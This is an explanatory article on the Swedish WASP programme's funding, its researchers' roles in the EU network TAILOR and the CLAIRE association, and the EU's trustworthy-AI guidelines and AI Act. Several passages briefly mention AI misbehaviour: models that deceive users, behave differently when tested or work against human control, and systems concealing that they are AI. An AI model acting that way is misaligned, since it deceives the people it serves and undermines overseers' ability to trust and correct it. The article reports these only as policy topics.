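# WASP researchers in the European trustworthy AI networks TAILOR and CLAIRE

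## WASP, its funding and the European idea of trustworthy AI

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is the largest individual research programme in Sweden, and most of its money comes from one private donor, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW). Some WASP researchers have also held leading posts in European AI networks, which receive public funding or campaign for it. Linköping University, WASP's host, coordinated TAILOR, a network of research centres that the EU funded from 2020 to 2024 to work on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. CLAIRE, an association that AI researchers launched in 2018 and have since renamed CAIRNE, advocates for AI research in Europe.

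In a report on its first ten years, WASP links the Swedish funding to the European posts, claiming that Sweden has taken a more active role in the EU thanks to the programme. WASP has an interest in making this claim, and whether it is true depends partly on what the programme funds. Much of that has little to do with Europe.

### From SEK 1.8 billion to SEK 7.2 billion

KAW announced the programme in May 2015 as the Wallenberg Autonomous Systems Program. An autonomous system is a machine or software that acts without a person steering each step, such as a self-driving car. Artificial intelligence was not yet in the title. The budget was SEK 1.8 billion over ten years. According to ECIU's *SEK 1.8 billion for research* (2015), a launch notice on the site of a European university network, the foundation provided 1.3 billion, and universities and companies provided the other 500 million. The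 first universities to take part were Chalmers in Gothenburg, KTH in Stockholm, Lund, and Linköping, which was the host. Peter Wallenberg Jr., the foundation's chair, stressed that the programme was for basic research and should not drive product development, though he wanted companies to acquire the expertise.

WASP expanded into AI two years later, when the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (2017) marked its centenary by giving a further SEK 1 billion for machine learning, deep learning and the mathematics behind them. Universities and companies were to add another half billion. Linköping University (2017) put the enlarged budget at SEK 3 billion up to 2026. In 2018 the programme took its present name and divided its AI research into two branches, one for machine learning and related methods and one for mathematics. WASP had therefore only recently become an AI programme when the European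 Commission convened its expert group on AI in June 2018.

In December 2019, KAW's board added nearly SEK 1.3 billion and extended the programme by three years, according to WASP's *Expansion of Sweden’s largest research project*. WASP (2022) announced another 725 million, with 180 million for cybersecurity, and WASP (2024) announced 70 million to spread AI methods through the other sciences. KAW's profile of the programme, *WASP*, from about 2025, puts the foundation's contribution at SEK 5.1 billion out of about 6.5 billion, up to 2031. WASP now puts the total at 7.2 billion, with 6.2 billion from KAW, and expects to run until at least 2034.

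| Date of figures | Programme runs to | Total, SEK billion | From KAW, SEK billion | KAW's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 2025 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 72% |
| December 2019 | 2029 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 76% |
| May 2022 | 2031 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 79% |
| About 2025 | 2031 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 78% |
| 2026 | at least 2034 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 86% |

The programme has quadrupled, and it depends on its donor more than it did at the start. The part from universities and companies was about 1.4 billion in the 2025 figures and is 1.0 billion in the newest ones. WASP does not explain the drop, which may only reflect a change in what it counts. (Anyone comparing documents should watch the number 6.2 billion: it was the whole budget in 2022 and is KAW's part alone today.)

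### What the programme pays for

WASP mainly funds people. About 900 researchers work in the programme, half of them doctoral students. In the foundation's profile, Anders Ynnerman, who directed WASP until the end of 2024 and then became chair of its board, compares running it to running a small university.

WASP's work happens at existing universities, six of which are now full partners. Umeå had joined the original four by late 2017. Uppsala, whose research groups had taken part as affiliates for years, became a partner in February 2026 and gained a seat on the board alongside the other partner universities and representatives of Swedish industry (Uppsala University, 2026). Örebro and Luleå still have affiliated groups. About 80 companies and other organisations collaborate with the programme.

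Doctoral students belong to a national graduate school as well as to their own university. They take courses at several partner universities, go on two study trips abroad and can apply to spend up to six months with a research group in another country. Industrial students divide their time between the university and an employer such as Ericsson or Saab. A third group, funded from outside WASP, gets the same courses and trips. The only course compulsory for everybody covers the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. WASP shares it with WASP-HS, a separate Wallenberg programme for the humanities and social sciences. Every WASP student therefore studies the questions behind trustworthy AI, whatever their thesis is about.

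By April 2025, WASP had admitted more than 740 doctoral students, and more than 180 had graduated. The goal is 600 graduates, at least 150 of them from industry. Ynnerman puts the pace at about one new PhD a week. At that pace, the remaining 420 or so would take eight years, until 2033, which is after the old end date of 2031 but within the new one. The pace may well pick up, since so many of those admitted were still working on their theses.

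WASP set out in 2015 to recruit 16 senior researchers. It had recruited 27 by the end of 2019, 75 by April 2025 and, on its latest count, 83 by May 2026, which exceeds its target of 80 by the end of 2031. The standard offer partly explains this growth. It covers the recruit's salary and one or two doctoral positions for four years, plus two postdoctoral positions of two years each, which gives a newcomer the means to build a group. WASP wants recruits to come from abroad, or at least to have substantial experience there, because moving professors between Swedish universities would not increase the national total. Most recruits are still men, though 9 of the 34 who came between 2022 and 2025 were women, compared with 7 of the 41 before them.

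Two other instruments connect the groups. Since 2021, WASP has awarded team grants of up to SEK 20 million over five years to established researchers from different fields. Nine of the 35 teams that applied in the first round won grants. Research arenas, which companies typically lead, give academics access to equipment and data that universities seldom have. One arena, for media and language, worked with the chip maker NVIDIA and the Swedish organisations RISE and AI Sweden to train GPT-SW3, a large language model for the Nordic languages.

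Europe has a small place in WASP's formal international work. The programme has agreements with nine universities and institutes abroad: Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Caltech, Mila in Montreal, Nanyang in Singapore, Imperial College London, ETH Zurich and Aalto in Finland. Only Aalto is in an EU country. Study trips have gone to places such as California, Singapore, Tokyo and London, and a Nordic partnership with AI centres in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland began only in early 2025. The posts in EU networks therefore probably came through individuals rather than through WASP's own foreign agreements. WASP mentions that several of the researchers who first managed the programme were already active in European research networks.

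### Fredrik Heintz

The most important person here is Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping who works on combining machine learning with automated reasoning. In WASP's *Fredrik Heintz*, an interview from his years as head of the graduate school, he says he was on the team that wrote the funding application and was offered the job of directing the school from the start. He calls accepting it "a career-changing decision". He has since handed the school to Daniel Axehill, a colleague at Linköping, and WASP now lists him as co-director for collaborations. He also used to direct WASP-ED, a related programme that helps Swedish universities teach AI more widely.

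Linköping University lists his European posts as coordinator of TAILOR and now of TrustLLM, a project to build open language models, first for the Germanic languages. It also lists him as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and as vice president for AI research at Adra, the association that forms the private side of an EU partnership on AI, data and robotics.

The Wallenberg post came first, by about three years. WASP may have given him the standing to lead in Europe, but the timing is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that an energetic organiser with the right research topic would have ended up in both places anyway.

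### What "trustworthy AI" means

"Trustworthy AI" has had a specific meaning in EU policy since 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group published its ethics guidelines. Heintz, a member of the group, describes its framework in the lecture slides *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). The framework treats AI as a means and never an end in itself, and requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

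The ethical part rests on four principles, which the group derived from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should complement and empower people. Prevention of harm covers safety and security, including people's mental and physical integrity. Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed among people. Explicability means that the makers of a system should be open about what it can do and what it is for, and that its results should be explained.

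Principles this general give an engineer little to work with, so the group turned them into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

An assessment list then turns the requirements into points to check. Developers should meet the requirements and keep checking that they do for as long as the system is in use.

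Privacy and data governance matter when, for example, a hospital wants outside researchers to train a diagnostic system on patient records that it cannot simply hand over. Heintz's slides describe a way around this that his group at Linköping has worked on. The hospital trains a generative model, a program that learns the statistical patterns in the real records, and uses it to produce artificial records of patients who do not exist. Two checks then verify that the artificial data are accurate enough to be useful and that they reveal nothing sensitive about real patients.

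The two checks conflict. The more closely the artificial records resemble the originals, the more useful they are for research, but the greater the risk that one of them is nearly a copy of a real person's file. A third difficulty is fairness, another of the seven requirements, which a system can fail even if it meets others. If the hospital has treated some groups of patients worse than others, a faithful imitation of its records will contain the same bias, so the Linköping researchers also design their models to correct for it.

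The guidelines bear on research policy because the expert group could state what a trustworthy system should be like, but for much of the list nobody had a dependable method of building one. In April 2024 Heintz told his audience that the main problems, including robustness, explainability, fairness and accountability, were still mostly unsolved. He had an interest in that conclusion, since he was running a network set up to work on them. But the hospital example suggests he was right, because each of its two checks needs a measure of accuracy or privacy and an agreed level at which the data pass.

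### How an EU research project works

The EU funds most work of this kind through competitive calls. The Commission publishes a work programme that sets out which calls will open and what each will fund. Universities, institutes and companies from several countries then form a consortium and submit a joint proposal. Independent experts score the proposals, and the Commission signs a grant agreement with the winners. One partner acts as coordinator, which means it submits the proposal, receives the grant, passes on the other partners' shares and answers to the Commission for the reports. The person in charge there is also called the coordinator and has to manage the whole consortium, which in TAILOR included 54 research centres in 20 countries.

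Researchers who want European money for trustworthy AI can apply only for what a call covers, so the wording of the work programme matters a great deal. The winners get a fixed sum for a fixed period and for tasks they described in advance. WASP's researchers also compete for their grants, but WASP itself answers to a single donor, KAW, which has repeatedly extended it and added new fields. WASP could also start quickly, and its first projects began less than six months after KAW announced it.

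## How TAILOR was built, funded and run

TAILOR was funded through ICT-48, a call in Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. In March 2020 the Commission picked four networks of AI laboratories, including TAILOR, and a project called VISION to coordinate them, with a total budget of EUR 50 million. TAILOR, which members of CLAIRE helped to start, was to work on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. Linköping University (2020) reported that the other three networks would work on machine learning (ELISE), AI for the media (AI4Media) and AI that improves human intelligence (HumanE-AI-Net).

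### Partners and dates

More than 130 universities and other organisations applied to join TAILOR. Heintz said that the project selected for quality, but that it also needed a broad range of expertise and wanted all of Europe in the network. The final consortium of 54 had 23 core partners, 10 from industry and 21 others. Many of the groups that were not selected became network members instead. *TAILOR*, the project page of its host, Linköping University, puts the number of member organisations at over 100.

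Other sources give different partner counts for TAILOR. Linköping reported 55 in March 2020, before the project started. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists 58 participants besides Linköping. Its list includes one participant that has left, as well as linked third parties, which are organisations that do part of a partner's work without having signed the grant agreement. Some also cite 150 laboratories, a figure that includes the network members.

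Sources also differ on TAILOR's dates. University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* gives 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, which is 48 months. AIoDP's *TAILOR*, an entry on a European AI portal, gives September 2021 to August 2023. The second set of dates can't be right, because TAILOR's first report to the Commission starts in September 2020 and the network was still taking applications for travel grants in April 2024. TAILOR's list of deliverables for its training work stops at month 36, but the second version of its handbook was due in month 46. Most likely the partners planned for three years and later got a fourth.

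### What EUR 12 million could buy

TAILOR's budget was about EUR 12 million. Spread evenly over 54 partners and four years, that comes to about EUR 55,000 per partner per year:

12,000,000 ÷ 54 ÷ 4 ≈ 55,600

The project also reserved EUR 1.5 million for grants that mostly connected its partners with outside laboratories. If that money came out of the same budget, the average falls to about EUR 49,000. That would roughly cover one junior researcher, or less than one where salaries are high. Core partners presumably got more and others less, but even twice the average would not support a research group.

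TAILOR paid for coordination more than for laboratories. It could cover part of a salary, a workshop or a few months abroad, but the partners had to find most of their research money elsewhere. Heintz said the four networks existed to do research that no single organisation could do, so the fairest way to judge TAILOR is by the cooperation between its partners.

### The case for combining three kinds of AI

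The network's full name is *Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization*, and the second half is a scientific thesis. Learning systems find patterns in data. Reasoning systems draw conclusions from explicitly written knowledge, such as traffic rules. Optimisation methods search for the best choice that satisfies a set of constraints, such as a timetable with no clashes. Researchers developed the three largely in separate communities, with their own conferences and incompatible ways of representing a problem.

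The argument for joining them starts from the weaknesses of each. A neural network can recognise a tumour in a scan, but it is hard to tell why it did so or to prove that it will respect a given rule. Logical systems can show every step of their reasoning but handle raw images and messy measurements badly. The draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the network's plan for the field, attributes some of the current distrust of AI to "black-box methods relying only on data" and says the success of deep learning has created the false impression that AI is just learning.

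The argument is reasonable, but the project treated it as settled from the start. According to the grant objective, integration was "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness. In April 2024 Heintz told an audience that trustworthy AI would "most likely" require it, which is easier to defend. Contributors to the roadmap also wrote that large language models could not manage even very simple deductions, and blamed this partly on the lack of integration with formal knowledge. That was a fair criticism of the models of the time, but it no longer holds. Systems built mainly on learning have gone much further in reasoning than TAILOR's founders expected, although being able to reason doesn't make a system trustworthy.

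TAILOR divided its research into five programmes, which it called work packages and numbered WP3 to WP7:

| Programme | Subject | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| WP3 | Trustworthy AI | Defining the dimensions of trustworthiness and finding ways to measure and achieve them |
| WP4 | Integration of AI paradigms and representations | Common frameworks in which a system can both learn from data and apply explicit knowledge |
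| WP5 | Deciding and learning how to act | Systems that choose actions and improve with experience |
| WP6 | Learning and reasoning in social contexts | Systems that have to deal with people and with other AI systems |
| WP7 | Automated AI | Tools that choose and adjust AI methods without an expert |

The link to trust is least obvious in WP7. Its researchers envisioned a program that would supervise an AI system after its release and adjust it when conditions changed. If the program could not guarantee safe use, it would warn the user to call in a human expert.

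WP3 worked with six dimensions of trustworthiness: explainability; safety and robustness; fairness; accountability and reproducibility; privacy; and sustainability. These follow the EU expert group's seven requirements fairly closely. The main omission is human agency and oversight, which has no dimension of its own. For each dimension, the roadmap called for methods to assess an existing system, repair it if it fell short and design a new one that complied from the outset. It also anticipated conflicts between the dimensions. Adding noise to personal data, for example, protects privacy but can make a model's decisions less fair or harder to explain.

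### A drone that has to stay above three metres

Earlier work from Linköping gives an example of combining data with explicit rules. In *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Tiger and Heintz (2020) consider a delivery drone flying where people walk. A sensible rule is that the drone must always stay more than 3 metres above the ground. Signal Temporal Logic is a formal language for writing such rules about quantities that change over time, and a monitoring program can check them while the drone flies.

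The drone's sensors are noisy, so it can only estimate its altitude as a probability distribution. In one of the paper's illustrations, the best estimate is above 3 metres, so the simple rule counts as satisfied even though there is a 10% chance that the drone is too low. The usual remedy is a fixed safety margin, but it has to be big enough for the worst conditions, perhaps 5 extra metres, so the drone flies needlessly high the rest of the time.

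Tiger and Heintz put the probability into the rule itself:

Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99

The drone must be at least 99% likely to be above 3 metres. Their implementation assumes that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, so the estimated altitude has to be at least 3 + 2.33σ metres, where σ is the standard deviation. With a σ of half a metre, the drone can fly as low as about 4.2 metres. If its positioning gets worse and σ rises to 2 metres, it has to climb to about 7.7 metres. The same language can express rules about predictions, such as a 99% chance of being above 3 metres two seconds from now, which gives the drone time to react before it breaks the limit.

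The monitor has to check the rule during the flight, so after each measurement it rewrites the rule into whatever still has to hold. "Reach the drop-off point within 60 seconds" becomes, one second later, "within 59 seconds". Tiger and Heintz prove that this rewriting gives the correct answer. They also prove that if measurements come at most one second apart, the monitor reliably detects only violations that last at least a second. In their example, it misses a 0.4-second dip in altitude and catches one of 1.5 seconds. Estimating the altitude between measurements helps detect short dips but causes some false alarms.

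All of this depends on the estimates never overstating the chance that the drone is safe, a condition Tiger and Heintz state openly. If the program that estimates the altitude is overconfident, the monitor will report 99% safety when the real figure is lower, and no proof about the logic can correct that. Tiger and Heintz also suggest monitoring the predictions to check that they are cautious enough.

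The journal accepted this paper in January 2020, more than seven months before TAILOR began, so it can't be credited to the project. It is better evidence of what Heintz's group brought to the network.

### Fair hospital records, and who paid for them

TAILOR helped to pay for the Linköping work on artificial patient records. In *Bt-GAN* (2024), Resmi Ramachandranpillai, Heintz and two colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on intensive-care records. In this type of system, one neural network generates artificial records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the artificial records become hard to spot. The full set of intensive-care records covered 33,798 patients, of whom 71% were White, 8% Black and 2% Asian.

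Such a network may reproduce a misleading link between a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and an outcome, such as death, or neglect small groups of patients. To counter these problems, the researchers penalised the generator for any statistical dependence between the attribute and the outcome, and sampled neglected groups more often during training. Bt-GAN kept such groups in their real proportions, whereas an earlier system, HealthGAN, had produced too few patients aged 45 or under and too few who died.

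They also tested it on two standard data sets outside medicine. One, COMPAS, holds scores that estimate how likely defendants in a Florida county are to reoffend, and earlier studies had found it biased against African Americans. The parity gap in the table is the difference in how often a classifier gives two groups the positive label, so zero means the classifier gives both groups that label equally often. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct.

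| COMPAS data | Precision | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.903 | 0.258 |
| FairGAN (earlier system) | 0.785 | 0.205 |
| DECAF (earlier system) | 0.874 | 0.003 |
| Bt-GAN | 0.896 | 0.002 |

DECAF had already almost closed the parity gap. On this measure, Bt-GAN's contribution was accuracy, since its artificial data were nearly as useful as the real data.

It is harder to say whether equal rates are the right goal, particularly in medicine. If one group of patients really dies more often from a disease, artificial records without that difference could mislead doctors who rely on them. The researchers acknowledge that fairness depends on the context and that healthcare is especially sensitive. Their method removes whichever link the user specifies, so someone still has to decide which links are unjust and which are medically real.

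The researchers acknowledge funding from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, ELLIIT (a research centre for information technology at Linköping and Lund) and TAILOR. They ran their computations on Berzelius, a supercomputer provided by the Wallenberg foundation. They don't say how much each funder contributed, so it is unclear from the paper whether it would have existed without the EU money. But at EUR 55,000 per partner per year, one would expect TAILOR to add to research that had other funders, as it did here.

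### The roadmap and the handbook

The roadmap was meant to set out research on trustworthy AI for 2022 to 2030 and to influence the Commission's future work programmes. The University of Bologna and Inria, the French computer science institute, did most of the writing. They first sent a questionnaire to the work package leaders, but got too few answers to build a roadmap from. They then held workshops within the research programmes and drew on three larger meetings about the public sector, transport and healthcare, which brought together 180 people from research, industry and politics.

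The roadmap is a strong survey of open problems but a weaker plan. The draft acknowledges that the ranking and timing of its actions are unfinished and leaves them to a second version. When Linköping presented the roadmap in October 2022, Heintz told Törneholm (2022), in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI*, that legal specialists were writing many of Europe's AI proposals without enough expert knowledge of AI, which researchers could supply. But funding bodies need priorities to choose between projects, and the first version gave them few. AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024), posted on a European AI portal more than three months after TAILOR ended, still presents the document as a first version.

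The handbook has a more modest purpose but will probably last longer. It is a free online encyclopedia for students, researchers and people outside the field, and it had 30 contributors by April 2024. Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council, one of its editors, said in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that it was needed because researchers in the area lacked common terms and definitions. One entry, for example, distinguishes pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, from real anonymisation.

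Its chapters follow the expert group's seven requirements, including human oversight, which the six dimensions leave out. The editors acknowledge that TAILOR did more work on privacy than on data governance, more on AI's use of energy and resources than on the well-being of society, and more on explaining opaque models after the fact than on transparency.

### Safety and language models

For TAILOR, safety mostly meant the reliability of a system with a defined task, such as a self-driving car. The roadmap calls for ways to verify that a system meets its specification and to measure how often, how badly and in which situations it fails. It also covers deliberate attacks and conditions that drift away from those in the training data. The contributors criticised AI researchers for testing performance on fixed benchmarks and neglecting safety, and wanted them to borrow from traditional safety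 engineering. They also cite research on side effects, the damage an AI agent does while pursuing its goal. This research is closer to what is now called alignment.

The roadmap has a section on language models, added because they became prominent after the proposal was written. It covers bias and toxic text, factual errors, the dominance of English, energy use, weak evaluation methods and Europe's dependence on American companies. It does not discuss models that deceive their users, behave differently when they detect signs of a test or work against human control. Few people in European research policy were discussing these problems in 2022, and Linköping presented the roadmap a month before ChatGPT came out.

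Money was also an obstacle. The roadmap cites a reported cost of $12 million for a single training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. TAILOR had about that much for 54 partners over four years, so it could study language models but could not have built a competitive one. In his 2024 slides, Heintz places that work under his other project, TrustLLM.

### Paying people to meet

TAILOR used the Connectivity Fund to reach beyond its own partners. According to its rules in *Visit AI Labs across Europe*, the fund paid for research visits of 1 to 12 months, especially by young researchers, between a TAILOR laboratory and an outside one, in either direction. It also supported workshops that brought together people from inside and outside TAILOR, but it could cover participants' costs only for those from outside.

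The fund had EUR 1.5 million and a limit of EUR 60,000 per grant, so it could pay for at least 25 grants if it spent everything, and for many more if most were for short visits. AI4Europe's *New projects funded by TAILOR Connectivity Fund* (2022) announced a round of awards, and its *TAILOR Connectivity fund* announced that the scheme had closed after a last deadline on 30 April 2024, but neither notice gives the total number of grants made.

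TAILOR also had a separate Collaboration Exchange Fund. In *Research Visit at the Eindhoven University of Technology*, a researcher from the Slovak institute KInIT describes spending three months with a Dutch group that automates machine learning. The researcher worked on how to choose the most useful training examples when there are only a few. TAILOR put other money into summer schools in Bologna, Barcelona and Lancaster. TAILOR, the other three networks and VISION founded the AI Doctoral Academy, which shares courses for PhD students.

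### Results after 18 months

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers September 2020 to February 2022. In that time TAILOR's researchers produced more than 100 scientific articles, over 50 of them in what the report classes as A-level venues, and helped to organise at least five conferences. Only "more than 14" of the articles, or roughly one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. The share is approximate because both counts are minimums.

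That is low for a network whose purpose was collaboration. The coordinators point to the pandemic, which stopped travel just as the project began, so the partners held no physical meetings in the first 18 months. The pandemic must explain part of the low figure. But research groups that are new to each other also need time to find a shared problem, and many of the articles published in 2021 must have grown out of work from before the project. The small grants can't have helped, because a group that gets most of its money elsewhere will mostly do the research it promised to its other funders.

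The 14 or so joint articles are therefore a better guide to TAILOR's own effect than the hundred, many of which the partners would probably have written anyway. But they leave out other joint work, such as the handbook and the roadmap. The count also stops in February 2022, when TAILOR had 30 months left and most of the research visits had not yet happened.

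## From the CLAIRE petition to the text of EU funding calls

CLAIRE had been asking for a far larger European network of AI laboratories for almost two years when the Commission picked TAILOR and the other ICT-48 networks.

### A CERN for AI

Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, launched CLAIRE on 18 June 2018 with a vision document that 600 people had signed. That April, 25 European countries had signed a letter of intent to work together on AI, and the Commission had published a preliminary AI strategy. According to CLAIRE, both helped to prompt the initiative.

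The founders modelled CLAIRE on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In an early outline, CLAIRE asked for a network of laboratories, some of them regional centres of excellence, and a central hub with a "Google-scale" computing centre, robotics laboratories and test sites. The hub's scientists would all be temporary visitors, so that it wouldn't draw talent away from the other laboratories.

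CLAIRE expected its plan to run for at least ten years and cost about ten times as much as a FET Flagship, then the EU's largest kind of research project. A Flagship cost about EUR 1 billion, so CLAIRE wanted roughly EUR 10 billion from the EU, national governments and industry together. It also wanted much of the research money to be awarded on researchers' track records instead of long proposals. That suits established professors, though the plan included separate opportunities for younger researchers.

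CLAIRE's founders quickly got the European Commission's attention. DFKI's *Scientists From All Across Europe Meet to Strengthen Europe's Global Position* announced that their Brussels symposium in September 2018 would have 100 participants and an opening session with Juha Heikkilä, who led the Commission's work on AI.

By 24 September CLAIRE's petition had 2,119 signatures, including Heintz's. He told WASP he wanted a broad investment for everyone in Europe, not a limited one that benefited a few large companies. His main example was healthcare, where AI could find patterns in more information than people can keep track of and help separate parts of the system plan together. The signatories also complained that much AI funding went to machine learning, only one part of the field. Heintz had a stake in this, because his research combines learning with reasoning. But he also said that WASP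 was mainly about technology and that the social sciences and humanities needed money too, which would not have helped his group.

### ELLIS and the first grants

ELLIS, a European network for machine learning, had called for a European laboratory before CLAIRE existed, and CLAIRE's founders credit it as an inspiration. They differed mainly in scope, as ELLIS wanted excellence in machine learning and CLAIRE wanted to fund all of AI, including planning, reasoning and optimisation. Most of the big advances since then have come from machine learning, which favours ELLIS's choice. There was still a case for spending some public money on the other fields, because they had fewer sponsors and companies were already spending heavily on machine learning.

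The ICT-48 call funded both approaches. ELISE grew out of ELLIS, while TAILOR came from CLAIRE's side. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences, one of TAILOR's partners, calls the network "a proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". Heintz belonged to CLAIRE's extended core team. CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations* also claims an important role in setting up HumanE-AI-Net. It lists AI4Media but claims no part in creating it. CLAIRE members therefore helped start at least two of the four networks, and CLAIRE's Hoos led VISION, the project that coordinated them.

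Membership figures show the same division. CLAIRE counted 88 of its member groups within TAILOR's 55 partners, 81 within HumanE-AI-Net's 53, and 12 within ELISE's 23. Groups can outnumber partners because one university can have several groups.

The call's title, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres", could almost have come from CLAIRE's outline. This doesn't prove that CLAIRE caused the similarity, because CLAIRE was itself partly a response to the Commission's strategy. The call had a budget of EUR 50 million, about half a percent of what CLAIRE had in mind, and gave the researchers a small version of their network but no hub.

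### CAIRNE and the argument over the name "CERN"

CLAIRE changed its acronym to CAIRNE on 1 October 2024, according to L3S, a German research centre and member of the network. CAIRNE explains on its website that the old acronym turned out to be a trademark, and that it made the change on its lawyers' advice after a legal challenge. The full name and the mission stayed the same.

The main demand, a CERN for AI, also reached the Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea. The Commission has since compared its AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres, and its plans for AI in science to CERN. Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison in *The European Commission is playing with words*. They argue that CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it stable public money and independence from industry and from any single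 government, and because it brought people and equipment together in one place. CESAER, an association of technical universities, drew attention to their article in a February 2026 notice, *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*.

RAISE, the Commission's programme for AI in science, instead links existing facilities across Europe. *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, an article in the news outlet Science|Business, reports that its core is a series of calls worth EUR 107 million. A Commission director defended the design by saying that a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw would both get access to large-scale AI. The disagreement is over whether Europe lacks access to computers, which a distributed system can provide, or a group of people large enough to compete with the American companies, which spreading the money around will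 not create.

Hoos and Irgens are right that RAISE is not a CERN. Their own idea has also changed somewhat. CLAIRE's early outline relied on industry contributions, but they now list purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's success.

### Who sat on the expert group

CLAIRE lobbied from outside the Commission, but by its own count its supporters included ten members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which advised the Commission directly. CLAIRE also had nine specialists write a formal response to the group's draft ethics guidelines.

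Countries had no seats in the group, so WASP's description of Heintz as "Sweden's representative" is misleading. Under the European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, people could apply in a personal capacity or to represent an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations could apply for their own seats. The Commission could also add public bodies without an open call, but Heintz presumably joined through the call, since WASP reports that he was asked to apply. Being Swedish may have helped, because the Commission wanted geographical balance among the individual experts.

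The European Commission had planned an expert group on AI with up to 30 members. According to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), it chose 52 from nearly 500 applications and planned separate meetings with representatives of the member states.

Besides the ethics guidelines and their assessment list, the group wrote recommendations on policy and investment.

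### Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing"

The sharpest criticism of the guidelines came from a member, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who represented the European University Association. He used "ethics washing" to mean companies prolonging an ethical debate to delay or prevent laws. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, including those from lobby groups, and only four ethics experts among the 52 members.

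Metzinger's main evidence concerned the "red lines". He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to list things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. By Metzinger's account, industry members pushed until the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" disappeared from the text. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and singled out the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

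Metzinger also disliked a change that two academics, rather than industry, had demanded. The draft had a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

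The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* excerpts an article in which Metzinger also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. A dishonest company with reliable AI would be better at behaving badly. One reply is that, under the guidelines, AI should be lawful and ethical as well as robust, and much of that applies to the people who build and use it. This answers the objection to the name, but a dishonest company could still ignore the guidelines because they were voluntary.

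In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, agreed with Metzinger about the whitewashing. He had helped Metzinger draft passages that the expert group did not use, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Metzinger had interests too. Times Higher Education reports that he urged universities to take the debate away from industry, and the expert group later recommended 720 new professorships in AI ethics, an idea he defended.

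Even so, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and Klöver and Fanta found them unusually concrete. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger said the basic European idea was exactly right.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

If the ethics debate was meant to prevent a law, it failed, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It is much harder to know whether the debate delayed the law. The act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It does not cover military AI. Three of Metzinger's four examples became binding rules in some form, five years after the group removed the red lines from its guidelines.

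The group's text survives mainly in the preamble, which recalls the guidelines and their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Several of those subjects, including human oversight, data governance and robustness, are also among the legal duties for high-risk systems. The group probably influenced the choice of subjects, but its members did not feel influential at the time. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, complained that the Commission had published its 2020 White Paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. They read about the paper in the press. They praised its proposal to check AI systems before sale but objected to limiting the checks to high-risk sectors.

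Klöver and Fanta do not mention Heintz in their account of these quarrels. His influence is easier to trace in research funding.

### How Adra writes its agenda

In May 2021, CLAIRE and ELLIS founded Adra with EurAI (the European association for AI researchers), BDVA (which works on data) and euRobotics. The partnership with the Commission began a month later, when Adra signed a memorandum, according to Ufuk Avrupa's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Robotics*. Irgens was Adra's first vice president for AI and research, and Heintz now holds much the same post.

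Adra's main instrument is a research agenda, the SRIDA, which it intends as the "principal inspiration" for the Commission's work programme. *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA* (Heintz, Linden and Geurts, 2023) describes how Adra produced the 2025–27 edition. Work began in June 2022. Three editors, one each for AI, data and robotics, met online every week, led by Heintz. They sent Adra's members a short first draft in January 2023 and then consulted members, national representatives and the public. Specialists wrote sections on the main priorities, which Adra calls "big tickets", by the end of August. Adra released the agenda in November 2023 and the final version in January 2024.

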